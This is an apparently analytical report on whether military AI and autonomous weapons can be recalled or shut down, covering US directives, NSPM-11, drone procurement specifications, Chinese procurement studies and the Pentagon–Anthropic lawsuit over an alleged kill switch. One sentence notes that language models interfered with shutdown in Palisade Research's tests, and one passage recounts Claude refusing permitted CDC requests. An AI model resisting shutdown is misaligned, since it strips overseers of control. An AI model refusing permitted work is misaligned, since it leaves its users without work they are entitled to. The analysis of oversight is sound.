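Even officials sometimes misstate their own rules. In a June 2026 statement quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the Pentagon claimed Directive 3000.09 maintains that a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not require a human in the loop, and it allows approval of weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention. An American colonel made a similar claim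 about the 2012 version in 2021, and CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* called him "simply wrong". Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the 2023 revision, was more accurate when he told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon system.

### NSPM-11 and the missing word

*National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, requires that the AI adopted by American military and intelligence agencies be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines controllability as being able to watch how a system runs and what results it produces, and to "take corrective action as needed". The memorandum does not use the words "deactivate" or "disengage", and it uses "disable" only in a clause about stopping companies and adversaries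 from disabling the government's systems.

This definition and the "governable" principle come from different kinds of text, not successive versions of the same rule, so comparing them does not show that the off-switch requirement has been dropped. NSPM-11 is a presidential memorandum that covers every kind of AI in the national security agencies, including software unrelated to weapons, while the directive is a detailed rule for weapons. The memorandum should be compared with the one it replaced, National Security Memorandum 25 of October 2024, and the 2023 directive with the revised directive that the president ordered. *National Security Memorandum on AI*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, summarises the 2024 memorandum as prioritising AI safety, security and talent acquisition.

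There are still reasons to take the new definition seriously. The president ordered the Pentagon to make the revised directive consistent with the memorandum's policy, and told agencies to update all their other relevant rules to match. A drafter who wanted to delete "deactivate" could argue that "corrective action" already covers it. The definition also doesn't specify when the correction must happen. Retraining a model after a mission is a corrective action, but it would come too late to protect the people the weapon had already hit. The phrase "as needed" also leaves unclear who decides whether correction is needed.

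The memorandum also contains evidence on the other side. Switching off a system is the most obvious corrective action, and nobody can take any against a weapon that ignores all orders after launch. The president told the Pentagon that the revised directive must ensure the adoption of AI systems that "respect the chain of command", which the memorandum defines as a succession of individuals. A munition that its commander cannot call off fits that instruction badly. He also told agencies to prioritise research into controllability, and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) repeats that the systems they field should be controllable.

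Earlier texts help to show how often governments broaden such wording for ordinary reasons. NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021, including one on governability that closely resembles the Pentagon's. In February 2023 the United States published a Political Declaration on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy, a set of non-binding commitments for other states to join, and it issued a revised version that November. The wording became less specific in both cases:

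| Text | Ability it calls for |
|---|---|
| Pentagon AI principles, 2020 | To disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour |
| NATO principles, 2021 | To take steps, such as disengaging or deactivating it |
| Political Declaration, February 2023 | To disengage or deactivate it |
| Political Declaration, November 2023 | To respond, for example by disengaging or deactivating it |
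| NSPM-11, 2026 | To monitor a system and take corrective action as needed |

The NATO text and the later version of the Political Declaration give deactivation as an example of a response and no longer require it. Many governments had to accept the wording, and broad wording is easier to agree on. The broad wording also makes technical sense, since switching off an aircraft's flight software in mid-air could be worse than letting the aircraft land. NSPM-11 leaves out even the example.

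The missing word should change an analyst's estimate only slightly. Suppose, for illustration, that broad wording of this kind covers 90% of non-recallable programmes and 60% of ordinary ones. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, which raises the probability that a programme is non-recallable from 5% to about 7%. The revised directive would be much better evidence, because the old version contained specific clauses that the Pentagon would have to keep, rewrite or remove.

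### Has the Pentagon revised the directive?

NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to issue the update, and ordered yearly reviews after that. On 24 July, Just Security described the revision as still pending. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has published it since then, or what happened to the deactivation wording. A missed deadline would not be informative on its own, because government departments often miss deadlines. Finishing the revision but withholding it would be more unusual, since the Pentagon released both earlier versions to the public.

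The timing of the order is also ambiguous. Human Rights Watch notes that the Pentagon must update or cancel its directives within ten years, so the 2023 revision was due anyway. The 2026 order came little more than three years later, but the president publicly said it was meant to speed up AI adoption and remove what he considered unnecessary barriers. An administration could want that whether or not it wanted weapons that nobody could recall.

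A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to warn against revising the directive hastily. He listed ensuring that weapons "allow for termination" among the directive's purposes. He requested answers by 26 June to six questions, which covered friendly fire, enemy manipulation, civilian harm and briefings for allies. He did not ask directly whether the new version would keep the deactivation clauses, though a written answer to that question would be useful evidence.

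Congress could put such a requirement into law through its annual defence bill. The defence act for fiscal 2024 already obliges the Pentagon to notify the defence committees within 30 days of modifying Directive 3000.09. It is unclear what became of the autonomous weapons provisions in the bill for fiscal 2027. Analysts should compare the House and Senate versions with the final act. Negotiators often drop a clause that only one chamber has passed, and its removal may reflect bargaining over something unrelated.

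Hegseth proposed a new Autonomous Warfare Command in autumn 2026, and exactly two months later its planners issued internal guidance with near-term deadlines (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). A new command will need its own procedures for launching and stopping autonomous weapons. Those procedures could matter more in practice than the directive, and the command may never publish them.

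### Deleted, moved or replaced

If the revised directive appears without its deactivation wording, the Pentagon may have deleted the requirement, moved it to a classified text, or replaced it with a broader one such as controllability. Public readers could not tell which from the missing wording alone.

A clause has been fully deleted only if no rule in force has the same effect. To confirm this, an analyst has to check the rest of the directive and the documents it cites. For example, the Pentagon stated in 2012 that a waiver could not remove the requirement for a legal review of a weapon. The 2023 waiver clause drops that exception, but another part of the 2023 directive still obliges the armed services to conduct legal reviews.

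A clause may also disappear because a government cancels the whole document that contained it. NSPM-11 rescinds the 2024 memorandum together with its "associated guidance", so an analyst also has to check the guidance and whether agencies have issued replacements.

When a state moves a requirement into a classified text, some public evidence usually remains. The public version may refer to an annex or a numbered instruction, and a minister can confirm in parliament that the requirement still applies without revealing how it works. The president ordered a classified annex to NSPM-11, which could hold details the Pentagon does not want to publish. It is reasonable for a state to keep the design of an abort signal secret, because an enemy could use the details to jam or forge it. The state has less reason to hide whether any abort signal is required, although it may still want an adversary to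 be uncertain.

When an official text replaces a deactivation clause with broader wording such as "corrective action as needed", the effect depends on later documents. Engineers cannot test for the new wording until someone turns it into a specific requirement, such as a maximum time between an abort order and the end of an attack. If test plans, training courses and operators' manuals still cover deactivation, the broader wording has probably changed little. The change is more serious if officials also remove deactivation from those documents or grant exceptions for weapons that can fly for hours.

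The same later documents help distinguish the other two cases. Operators have to learn how to stop a weapon even when the rule requiring it is secret, so if the clause was moved, their training should still include a stop procedure. If the clause was deleted, the procedure should gradually disappear from new weapons, though that could take years because older weapons and manuals remain in use. An analyst who sees only the public directive should treat the three explanations as separate hypotheses and avoid reporting a "removed kill switch".

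### AI that initiates actions

American doctrine on delegated authority has also changed. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its joint targeting doctrine, which sets out how the armed forces choose what to attack. According to Bloomberg's June report, which NDTV republished, a new chapter on the future of targeting describes current practice as "human in the loop", meaning a human initiates each action. The chapter also describes an expected move to systems in which AI initiates actions and a human monitors them. It adds that the speed of war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

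The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. The reply describes present practice, so it does not necessarily conflict with the new chapter, which describes a possible future. However, the reply does not define "critical" and leaves room for AI to make other decisions. It also does not commit the Pentagon to keeping the present arrangement.

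The doctrine also warns against over-reliance on AI without human oversight, holds commanders responsible for the effects and timing of attacks, and calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" without supplying them. These passages fit poorly with a plan to remove commanders from control, but they are weak evidence against one because cautious statements are as easy to write as bold ones.

A state can let an AI start attacks and still keep the power to stop them, but this changes what happens when people do nothing. If a human must initiate every attack, no new attack begins when the operator is distracted or the link is broken. If the AI initiates and a human only monitors, the attack goes ahead unless somebody intervenes in time. It therefore matters what the system does when the monitoring link fails. A rule that the AI's authority lapses as soon as nobody can monitor it would be evidence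 that the system can be recalled. It would be more worrying if the authority continued until a commander cancelled it, particularly if jamming could also block the cancellation. Bloomberg's account describes neither rule.

The Pentagon has not released the doctrine, but this is weak evidence of concealment. The document is unclassified, and the September 2024 edition, which predates the chapter on AI, is not public either. Earlier editions have appeared online, sometimes after requests under the Freedom of Information Act, but the most recent public one dates from 2018. When Bloomberg asked about the revision, the Joint Staff called it significant and attributed it to a multi-year process. Refusing to release the new edition under the Freedom of Information Act, or classifying it, would be stronger evidence.

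### Chinese and Russian texts

Chinese diplomats have addressed the ability to stop an autonomous weapon more directly than American officials. In a 2018 position paper for United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, China listed five characteristics of the weapons that the talks should cover. One was "impossibility for termination", meaning nobody can stop the device once it has started. In 2022 China proposed a ban on "unacceptable" weapons with those characteristics. It described acceptable autonomous weapons as ones that stay under human control and people can suspend at any time.

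China's position comes close to publicly rejecting weapons that cannot be recalled. But its definition of an unacceptable weapon is very narrow, because the weapon must have all five characteristics. A highly autonomous weapon with an off switch would escape the ban, so China can support the ban without giving up much. Position papers for diplomats also do not bind engineers, and China has no known public counterpart to Directive 3000.09 that would show whether its armed forces have made the principle a design requirement.

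Russia has taken a similar position in the same talks, but it says in its working papers that either a human operator or a higher-level control system should be able to change an autonomous weapon's mode of operation, including by partly or completely deactivating it. The higher-level system could itself be automated, so a weapon might satisfy this wording even if another machine controlled its deactivation. Russia also insists that each state should choose its own forms of human control. It counts limits on targets, time and area among them, and these can still work when communications fail. The V2U munition reportedly attacks without an operator where radio control is impossible. It could be consistent with the Russian position if it has such limits or responds to a stop order whenever the link works, but whether it does either is not publicly known.

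Chinese military writers expect an opponent to attack the networks that connect sensors, commanders and weapons, partly because they plan to do the same to an opponent. This gives them a reason to want weapons that can keep operating without a link. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) and found that Chinese defence experts also worried about whether their networks would withstand attack and whether military AI would be reliable. Doubts about reliability give officers a reason to keep a way of stopping the software.

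China's political system may also discourage it from giving a machine authority it cannot take back. The People's Liberation Army is the armed force of the Communist Party, and political commissars share authority with commanders in its units. Xi Jinping, as chairman of the Central Military Commission, has insisted on his personal responsibility for military affairs. A leadership that does not fully trust its generals would take a large risk by letting software act beyond its control. This lowers the prior probability that China would choose a system no commander can stop.

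The argument is much weaker for systems that the central leadership can stop but local commanders cannot, since a leader who distrusts his officers may want such systems. Central control also depends on communications, and a leadership that expects to lose them must either accept that distant units will stop fighting or authorise them in advance to continue. It could set that authority to expire after a fixed time unless the centre renews it. Rules on who may cancel an automated order, and on how long advance permission lasts, would therefore be better evidence of Chinese intentions than another general statement about human control.

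## Procurement records: specifications for jammed and cut-off conditions

Purchase documents are a better place than doctrine to look for a state's decision to build a drone that nobody can recall, provided the relevant page is public. Someone has to tell the manufacturer what to build or what to leave out, and a purchase document describes one product that a government intends to buy, whereas a directive sets rules for a whole class of weapons.

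### What each document contains

A military purchase usually begins with a short notice or problem statement describing the task, the expected conditions and the deadline. The buyer then issues a tender, or formal invitation to bid, which may include a technical specification listing the properties the product must have. After choosing a winner, the buyer may publish an award notice with the company's name and the price. The contract and the test plan come last, and governments rarely publish them in full.

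| Document | Usual contents | What it can show about recall |
|---|---|---|
| Problem statement | Task, conditions, deadline | Whether the buyer wants to keep a link to the weapon |
| Tender with specification | Measurable requirements | Lost-link behaviour, time limits, abort functions |
| Award notice | Winner, price, short description | Very little |
| Contract and test plan | Final requirements, conditions for payment | Whether the supplier must prove that recall works |

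Award notices are the least useful procurement records for finding specifications for jammed and cut-off conditions. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) used Chinese award notices to identify the Chinese military's AI suppliers. They left the technology to a later study of bid solicitations, which contain more detail about what the military is buying.

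Requirements can also change between procurement stages. A buyer may drop an abort receiver during negotiations to lower the price, but the original tender would still list it. An analyst should therefore record which stage a document comes from and look for later documents before drawing conclusions.

Fast purchases may leave less detail in public records. Project Artemis is an American programme to buy cheap, long-range attack drones. According to the Japanese trade site DRONE.jp, officials took just over four months to write the problem statement, open the bidding, assess 165 proposals, watch flight demonstrations and begin contract negotiations. A buyer moving that quickly has a reason to describe the problem briefly and settle the details with the winners in private.

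### Keeping the link or managing without it

The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, runs the Artemis drone project. Its award notice, *Four companies selected to provide long range one way unmanned platforms*, describes one-way drones with ranges from 50 to more than 300 kilometres. The drones must work without satellite navigation and be "functional in disrupted, disconnected, intermittent and low-bandwidth" conditions.

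The National Security Innovation Network (NSIN), another Pentagon office that works with technology companies, took a different approach in its call for proposals, *Project GI* (2025). The first problem it lists is how to attack targets when an enemy contests the whole radio spectrum, and the desired solutions include ones that "guarantee two-way communication between the platform and operator". Defense Daily reports a similar approach in a DIU solicitation that requires products to cope with jamming and spoofing. DIU encouraged bidders to offer several communications pathways, including mesh networks, in which each device can relay messages for the others.

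DIU and NSIN expect jamming in all three solicitations. The Artemis drones must work when the link fails, while the other two solicitations call for a link that keeps working. A link that survives jamming can carry an abort order, so a requirement to preserve it is slight evidence that the buyer wants to keep control. Filing all three under "denied environments" would hide this difference.

Even under the conditions in the Artemis wording, an abort order could sometimes reach the drone. It could not arrive while the drone was fully disconnected, but it could arrive over an intermittent link when the connection returned, and a low-bandwidth link might carry it at any time. Flights would often last long enough for the order to be useful. At an illustrative speed of 150 kilometres per hour, a drone needs 20 minutes to fly 50 kilometres and two hours to fly 300.

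### Why buyers ask for protection against jamming

Harvard's Belfer Center describes two ways to disrupt satellite navigation. Jamming drowns out satellite signals with noise, while spoofing sends false signals that mislead a receiver about its position. Electronic warfare units have disrupted GPS continuously across the Ukrainian theatre since 2022. Ukrainian intelligence assessments from 2024 found that the disruption worsened the performance of the Excalibur, a GPS-guided artillery shell, and of kits that turn ordinary bombs into guided glide bombs.

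A requirement for jam resistance is not by itself evidence that a buyer wants a system to resist shutdown. A guided shell needs protection against jamming even though no commander expects to call it back. Civilians need such protection too. The Belfer Center reports that Iranian forces disrupted satellite navigation for more than a thousand commercial vessels on a single day in March 2026, which would give a shipping company reason to buy a more resistant receiver.

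Any competent buyer of long-range drones will now ask for drones that can operate under jamming. The earlier illustration used an assumed share of 70% for ordinary military AI programmes that ask for this. The share is probably higher for long-range drones, which would push the likelihood ratio even closer to 1. The behaviour the buyer wants from the drone once jamming starts is more informative.

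### Specification lines that reveal more

The obvious line to look for in a specification is lost-link behaviour, meaning what the drone must do when it loses contact with its operator. A requirement to return home or self-destruct after ten minutes without contact is good evidence that the buyer wants to contain the weapon. A requirement to continue is only weak evidence of the opposite, because an enemy with a jammer could otherwise send every drone home. It matters more whether the drone flies on to a target that an operator chose before launch or searches for one of its own, and whether it keeps listening for orders, so that a commander can call it off as soon as the jamming weakens.

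Time and area limits can both contain a weapon that its operators can no longer reach, but an area limit works only if the drone can determine its position. An enemy who spoofs its satellite navigation may in effect move the boundary. With a hypothetical drift of 1% of the distance flown, a drone on backup navigation could be three kilometres outside its area after 300 kilometres. A careful specification would state how accurately the drone must keep to its area without satellite navigation, and what it must do when it can no longer determine its position reliably.

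Self-neutralisation means that a weapon disarms or destroys itself, for example when it runs out of fuel or fails to find a target. This protects people who come across the wreck. It usually happens too late to replace a recall order, but a buyer who pays for it has at least considered how the weapon will stop being dangerous.

An authenticated abort is a stop order that the weapon can check before carrying it out. In one common design, the commander's transmitter combines the order with a secret key and a message number to produce a short code. The drone repeats the calculation with its own copy of the key and aborts only if the two codes match. The message number prevents an enemy from reusing a recorded order. The whole message may need only a few hundred bits, while live video can take a million bits or more every second, so an abort can get through on a link far too poor for an operator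 to steer by. A specification could require the drone to be able to receive an abort after the video has failed, and set the last moment before impact at which it must still carry out the order.

Re-tasking after launch means giving a weapon a new target or route in flight. A drone that accepts such orders already has the receiver that an abort command needs, so adding one mostly requires software changes. An analyst who searched only for "abort" or "recall" would miss a re-tasking requirement.

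The strongest specification would require the supplier to demonstrate recall before the buyer accepts the product, so that the supplier loses money if recall does not work. The number of trials also matters. If a drone obeys the abort order in 20 out of 20 trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take 299 trials without a failure.

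The US Defense Innovation Unit tested Artemis drones over four days in Alaska. ArcticToday's *Jammed and confused* reports that officials wanted to see whether the drones could find, track and hit targets with some accuracy while their navigation and communication signals were unreliable. A drone could pass that test even if no one could call it back. To test recall as well, officials would have to send an abort order after launch with the jammers still running.

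A weapon may have an abort function even if its published specification doesn't mention one. Buyers often cite a common technical standard instead of repeating its contents, so the abort requirement may be in that standard or in a classified annex. The buyer may also have omitted the function to save money. DRONE.jp reports that Congress wanted Artemis to deliver loitering munitions cheap enough to field in large numbers. The omission would be most significant in a long, detailed specification for an expensive weapon with hours of endurance.

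### Applying the list to Project G.I.

NSIN's requirement for guaranteed two-way communication bears on some of these lines and leaves others open:

| Specification line | What the two-way communication requirement implies |
|---|---|
| Lost-link behaviour | Open; the platform still needs instructions for when the link fails |
| Time and area limits | Open; a link sets neither |
| Self-neutralisation | Open |
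| Authenticated abort | Feasible, if the platform accepts a stop order over the link |
| Re-tasking after launch | Feasible over the same link |
| Recall test as a condition of acceptance | Open |

The requirement is slight evidence against a non-recallable weapon, because the buyer wants orders to reach the platform during an attack. But the link's stated purpose is to deliver "kinetic effects", meaning strikes, and an operator could use it to choose a target without being able to cancel the attack afterwards. "Guarantee" is also optimistic, since a powerful jammer close to the receiver can block almost any radio link.

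The wording is also not binding. NSIN gives two-way communication as an example of a desired solution, so a company may propose something else. Companies responding to another problem in the same call had to submit their ideas by 15 November 2025 and would hear back by 20 December. That timetable suits a quick comparison of ideas, and any binding recall requirement is more likely to appear in the winners' contracts and test plans.

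### Project Agincourt and visible growth

The United States is also reorganising how it buys such weapons. By early July 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered the creation of a single portfolio manager for uncrewed systems (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). On 30 September he announced Project Agincourt, a one-year effort to unite the military's scattered drone programmes under the proposed Autonomous Warfare Command. Owen West, who took leave as director of the Defense Innovation Unit, leads the project.

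Vincent obtained the project's one-page memo of 30 November. It sets deadlines of 7 January 2027 for sending the president a nominee for commander and 1 October 2027 for the command to reach its first level of operational capability. The memo describes a mission to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities". According to the National Law Review, the Army's guidance of 1 October calls for faster fielding of autonomous artillery and other fires, combat vehicles and breaching systems by fiscal 2028.

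A foreign analyst could follow all of this from public sources, and could easily misread it as a sign that machines are slipping out of human control. The mission statement covers speed, quantity and cost, so it is as consistent with a force in which every drone obeys an abort order as with one in which none does. Suppose again that 5% of programmes are non-recallable. If the number of programmes doubles from 100 to 200, the expected number of non-recallable ones rises from five to ten, but the probability that any particular programme is non-recallable stays at 5%. Growth is therefore a reason to worry more about the total danger and to spend more on finding out which programmes are non-recallable, but it is not evidence about recall.

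An analyst would learn more from the arrangements for testing. The portfolio manager's office is to prototype a new buying process that emphasises rapid testing and fielding, while a separate joint task force handles operational testing. A Senate committee's version of the defence bill for fiscal 2027 would create a similar command with its own authority over operational tests. Whoever holds that authority could refuse to field a drone that fails a recall test, or skip the test to save time. The Senate would have to confirm the four-star commander, so senators could ask which the nominee intends to do.

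### Studies of Chinese procurement notices

China publishes thousands of notices about what its armed forces want to buy, partly to attract companies outside the state-owned defence industry. Zhou's *China opens military contracts worth billions of yuan to private companies* describes an earlier round in which the People's Liberation Army (PLA) invited private firms to join research projects worth an estimated 6 billion yuan ($870 million).

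The most detailed studies of these notices come from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). McFaul and colleagues collected 2,857 AI-related award notices that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. The 2,090 notices that included a price totaled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000, which is too little to buy a major weapon. There were 1,039 notices from May to December 2023 and 1,249 from the same months of 2024, an increase of about 20% (the paper gives 16%). The PLA was clearly buying more AI, but these figures don't show who can stop the systems it bought.

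For *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) collected more than 9,000 procurement requests from the same two years, including tenders, requests for quotations and early notices of intent. They used keywords and a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, to decide which documents were related to AI. They also used the model to translate the requests and extract the main details. They then read a large subset themselves and checked the translations against the Chinese originals when they analysed individual requests.

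The total is based on a broad definition of "AI-related" that included data storage, virtual reality and smart manufacturing. One request, for a security system, included over 1,000 cameras and more than 130 pairs of translation glasses. The researchers did not count requests by technique or military task because many were too vague to classify, so readers cannot use the study to work out what share of Chinese military AI projects involve autonomous weapons.

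Its findings on communications mostly point towards closer control. One request was for a system to control more than 80 airborne assets at once, at distances of over 200 miles. Those aircraft would need to accept orders in flight, so the request is closer to NSIN's two-way link than to a munition with no receiver. It does not show what the aircraft would do if the link failed. Other requests were for networks to connect soldiers with vehicles and aircraft, ways to pass data within swarms of uncrewed vehicles, and algorithms to counteract enemy jamming.

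The paper also reports many requests for decision support systems, software that recommends targets or plans to commanders. It suggests that the PLA may want these partly because the PLA does not trust its own officers' judgment. This could weaken recall in practice even if every weapon has an abort receiver. An officer whose superiors bought the software to correct his judgment may hesitate to overrule it, and the technical specification would not show this.

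The requests most likely to mention lost-link behaviour are largely missing from Probasco and colleagues' study. They found no requests for major weapons systems, and they held back most of the material on robots and autonomous vehicles for later papers. They also had no access to classified documents. McFaul and colleagues point out that a company which does well on a public contract may go on to win non-public ones. An experimental drone could therefore appear in public records as a prototype but be absent from them by the time engineers decide whether to fit an abort receiver. The public requests show only what the PLA asked for, since Probasco and colleagues could not establish which projects succeeded or entered service.

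The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*, which summarizes an essay by the three CSET researchers, reports that the PLA is testing AI for uncrewed combat vehicles and experimenting with drone swarms and autonomous decision-making. This doesn't establish whether anyone can stop these systems. Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* draws on three years of procurement documents and finds that the PLA is adopting commercially available language models. Models of this kind sometimes interfered with shutdown in Palisade Research's tests.

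The search method strongly affects what researchers find. The data company Datenna holds more than 850,000 PLA procurement records dating back to 2020. In Datenna's *Artificial Intelligence and the People's Liberation Army* (2025), a search for two Chinese keywords, meaning roughly "smart" and "intelligence", produced 1,617 tenders. CSET's broader method found more than five times as many documents in only two years of records. Neither search targeted requirements for recalling a system. Finding these would require searching for the Chinese terms for lost link, return, self-destruction and abort, and including ordinary drone tenders that never mention AI.

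### Has access to Chinese records narrowed?

Access to procurement records appears to have narrowed but not closed entirely. Probasco and colleagues write that the requests they studied are no longer accessible online, which is partly why they do not cite individual documents. Other researchers therefore cannot easily check whether a request for swarm control included a line about lost communication links that Probasco and colleagues had no reason to mention.

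Foreign scholars had already begun to lose access to other Chinese databases by July 2023. The China Project's *Cut off from China’s data and info, overseas academics, analysts get crafty* (2023) describes how some used a virtual private network to appear to be in China, or bought the material from sellers on Chinese shopping sites. More recently, California Insider's *China’s Reverse Firewall* reported that several Chinese ministries' websites appeared to be blocking visitors from abroad. The ministries it named deal with civil affairs, natural resources and housing, so this is evidence of a general trend, not of a decision about military procurement.

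SCMP's *China’s military disqualifies procurement company for ‘serious risks’ of leaked secrets* reports that the PLA barred a tender agency from new equipment contracts, partly because it had stored many confidential documents on unprotected computers. Other agencies may respond by publishing less than the rules allow.

Some records were still available in 2026. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) analysed Chinese procurement contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026 and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted American-designed chips. Costello's *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (2026) used more than 3,800 military and government records. Both studies tracked chips, which are easy to search for by model name. An abort function is harder to find because it has no product number and the public notice may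 never mention it.

Analysts should save copies of notices when they first appear, so that they can compare them with later versions, and record which kinds disappear. If the PLA withdraws every notice, including those for cameras and translation software, the most likely explanation is a general tightening of secrecy. Withdrawing the notices for drone control systems while leaving those for cameras online would be more suspicious, although protecting the design of a radio link from American jammers would also explain it.

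## Contracts and court filings: who outside the state can disable a system

Governments rarely publish their military AI contracts in full, but a lawsuit can make the buyer and supplier describe the terms in public and answer each other's claims. A 2026 lawsuit between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude language models, did this. The Pentagon claimed that Anthropic might switch off its AI during a war, and a judge asked for evidence.

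### The terms Anthropic refused

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. By January 2026, the company's usage policy for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

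In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and AI surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out such warfare reliably, and that lawmakers had not considered AI surveillance when they wrote existing law. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to provide its services without the restrictions.

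The demand for "all lawful uses" is poor evidence of a non-recallable programme, because it would cover autonomous weapons with or without a working abort receiver. The dispute was over what the Pentagon could use the model for, and neither side proposed that commanders should lose the ability to stop it.

Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and on 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws. Section 3252 concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 concerns the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product.

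### The alleged switch

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, wrote the four-page memo that justified the designation. He warned that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" its model or change the model's behaviour during a military operation. Engadget's *Defense Department says Anthropic poses 'unacceptable risk' to national security* quotes a March court filing in which government lawyers repeated the claim. They argued that the company "could attempt to disable its technology" if it felt someone was crossing its "red lines".

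Michael also said that Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon in December 2025 that it would have to call the company in real time for permission to make an exception to a red line. Such a requirement would give the supplier something like a veto, but only if the buyer honoured the contract. Lin found that Anthropic could not enforce its usage policy by technical means or directly see how the Pentagon used Claude.

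Anthropic said in sworn evidence that once it delivers a model to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors, the model stays as it is, and the company cannot "access, alter, or shut down" it or read what users type. According to the evidence, Anthropic has to train a replacement to change anything, and the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test the new model before anyone uses it in operations. The company also said that the commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can intervene when they detect harmful activity, but the government version has only a monitor that records risk scores, which Anthropic can't see. In April the company told the appeals court in Washington that it had no "kill switch", as Axios' *Anthropic* reported.

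At a hearing on 24 March covered by S&P Global, Lin asked why "someone questioning the way things work" would lead to suspicion of a kill switch. She was referring to Anthropic's conduct in the contract talks. Eric Hamilton, the government's lawyer, argued that Anthropic might manipulate a future update. He did not dispute that the company had no access to models already in use. He also conceded that the government had no evidence Anthropic could update Claude on Pentagon systems without consent, and said an audit was under way.

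By the time Lin ruled on 27 August, the government had also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, and it now relied on a loss of trust in the company. Lin found that officials' behaviour did not fit a real fear of sabotage. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael had emailed Amodei about a draft contract, saying "I think we are very close here."

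In a ruling of this kind, "undisputed" means that the government offered no contrary evidence. It does not mean that an independent engineer inspected the systems, and it is unclear what the audit found. But the government had five months, access to its own systems and a strong reason to present evidence of a remote switch if one existed. Its failure to do so is fairly good evidence that Anthropic had no such switch.

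Government agencies could cut off their own access to Claude. Within days of the president's order, the Office of Personnel Management had blocked access to it and the Department of Homeland Security had told staff to set up firewall blocks. The Pentagon allowed itself up to 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. It had the authority to stop using Claude immediately, but it had built the model into its work. A commander who can turn a system off may still hesitate to do so if his staff can no longer do their jobs without it.

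### Influence over the next version

A supplier can also limit a system before delivery. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Anthropic's Claude refused some of the agency's requests. The refusals came from restrictions meant for the general public, not from Anthropic stepping in to block them, and the company worked with the agency to fix the problem.

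On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, relied on this kind of influence when it voted two to one to uphold the designation under the 2018 law. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas as writing that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse national security tasks. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority responded on the kill switch by saying that Anthropic shapes every new version through training and that the Pentagon cannot rely on AI systems that "remain trapped in amber".

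The two courts reached different verdicts, but neither found that Anthropic could access a deployed model. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the majority thought the training alone could constrain military operations. For an analyst, these kinds of control differ in when they take effect. A remote switch can stop a system during a battle. A refusal that comes from training is present from installation, so the buyer can find it in testing. A supplier who withholds new versions makes the system less useful over months or years.

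The legal label "supply chain risk" is also a poor guide to who can disable a system. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* warns that the majority's reading of the law could cover any company that can send software updates or cut off a customer who does not pay. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought Congress meant the law to address deliberate subversion and deception.

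Lin's permanent injunction against the other designation remains in force. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case it had lost, and that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and out of its contractors' work for it.

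### NSPM-11's clause on suppliers

While the cases were in court, the president turned the Pentagon's complaint into general policy. His June 2026 memorandum on AI in national security, NSPM-11, directs agencies to ensure that "no commercial entity or adversary possesses the capability" to prevent the use of an AI system that American forces depend on, to disable or degrade it, or to materially modify it "without Federal Government knowledge and approval".

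The clause covers what a supplier can do, so a supplier that can log in remotely or revoke a licence fails the test even if it promises never to do so. The Claude models already installed at the Pentagon would pass, based on the evidence before Lin.

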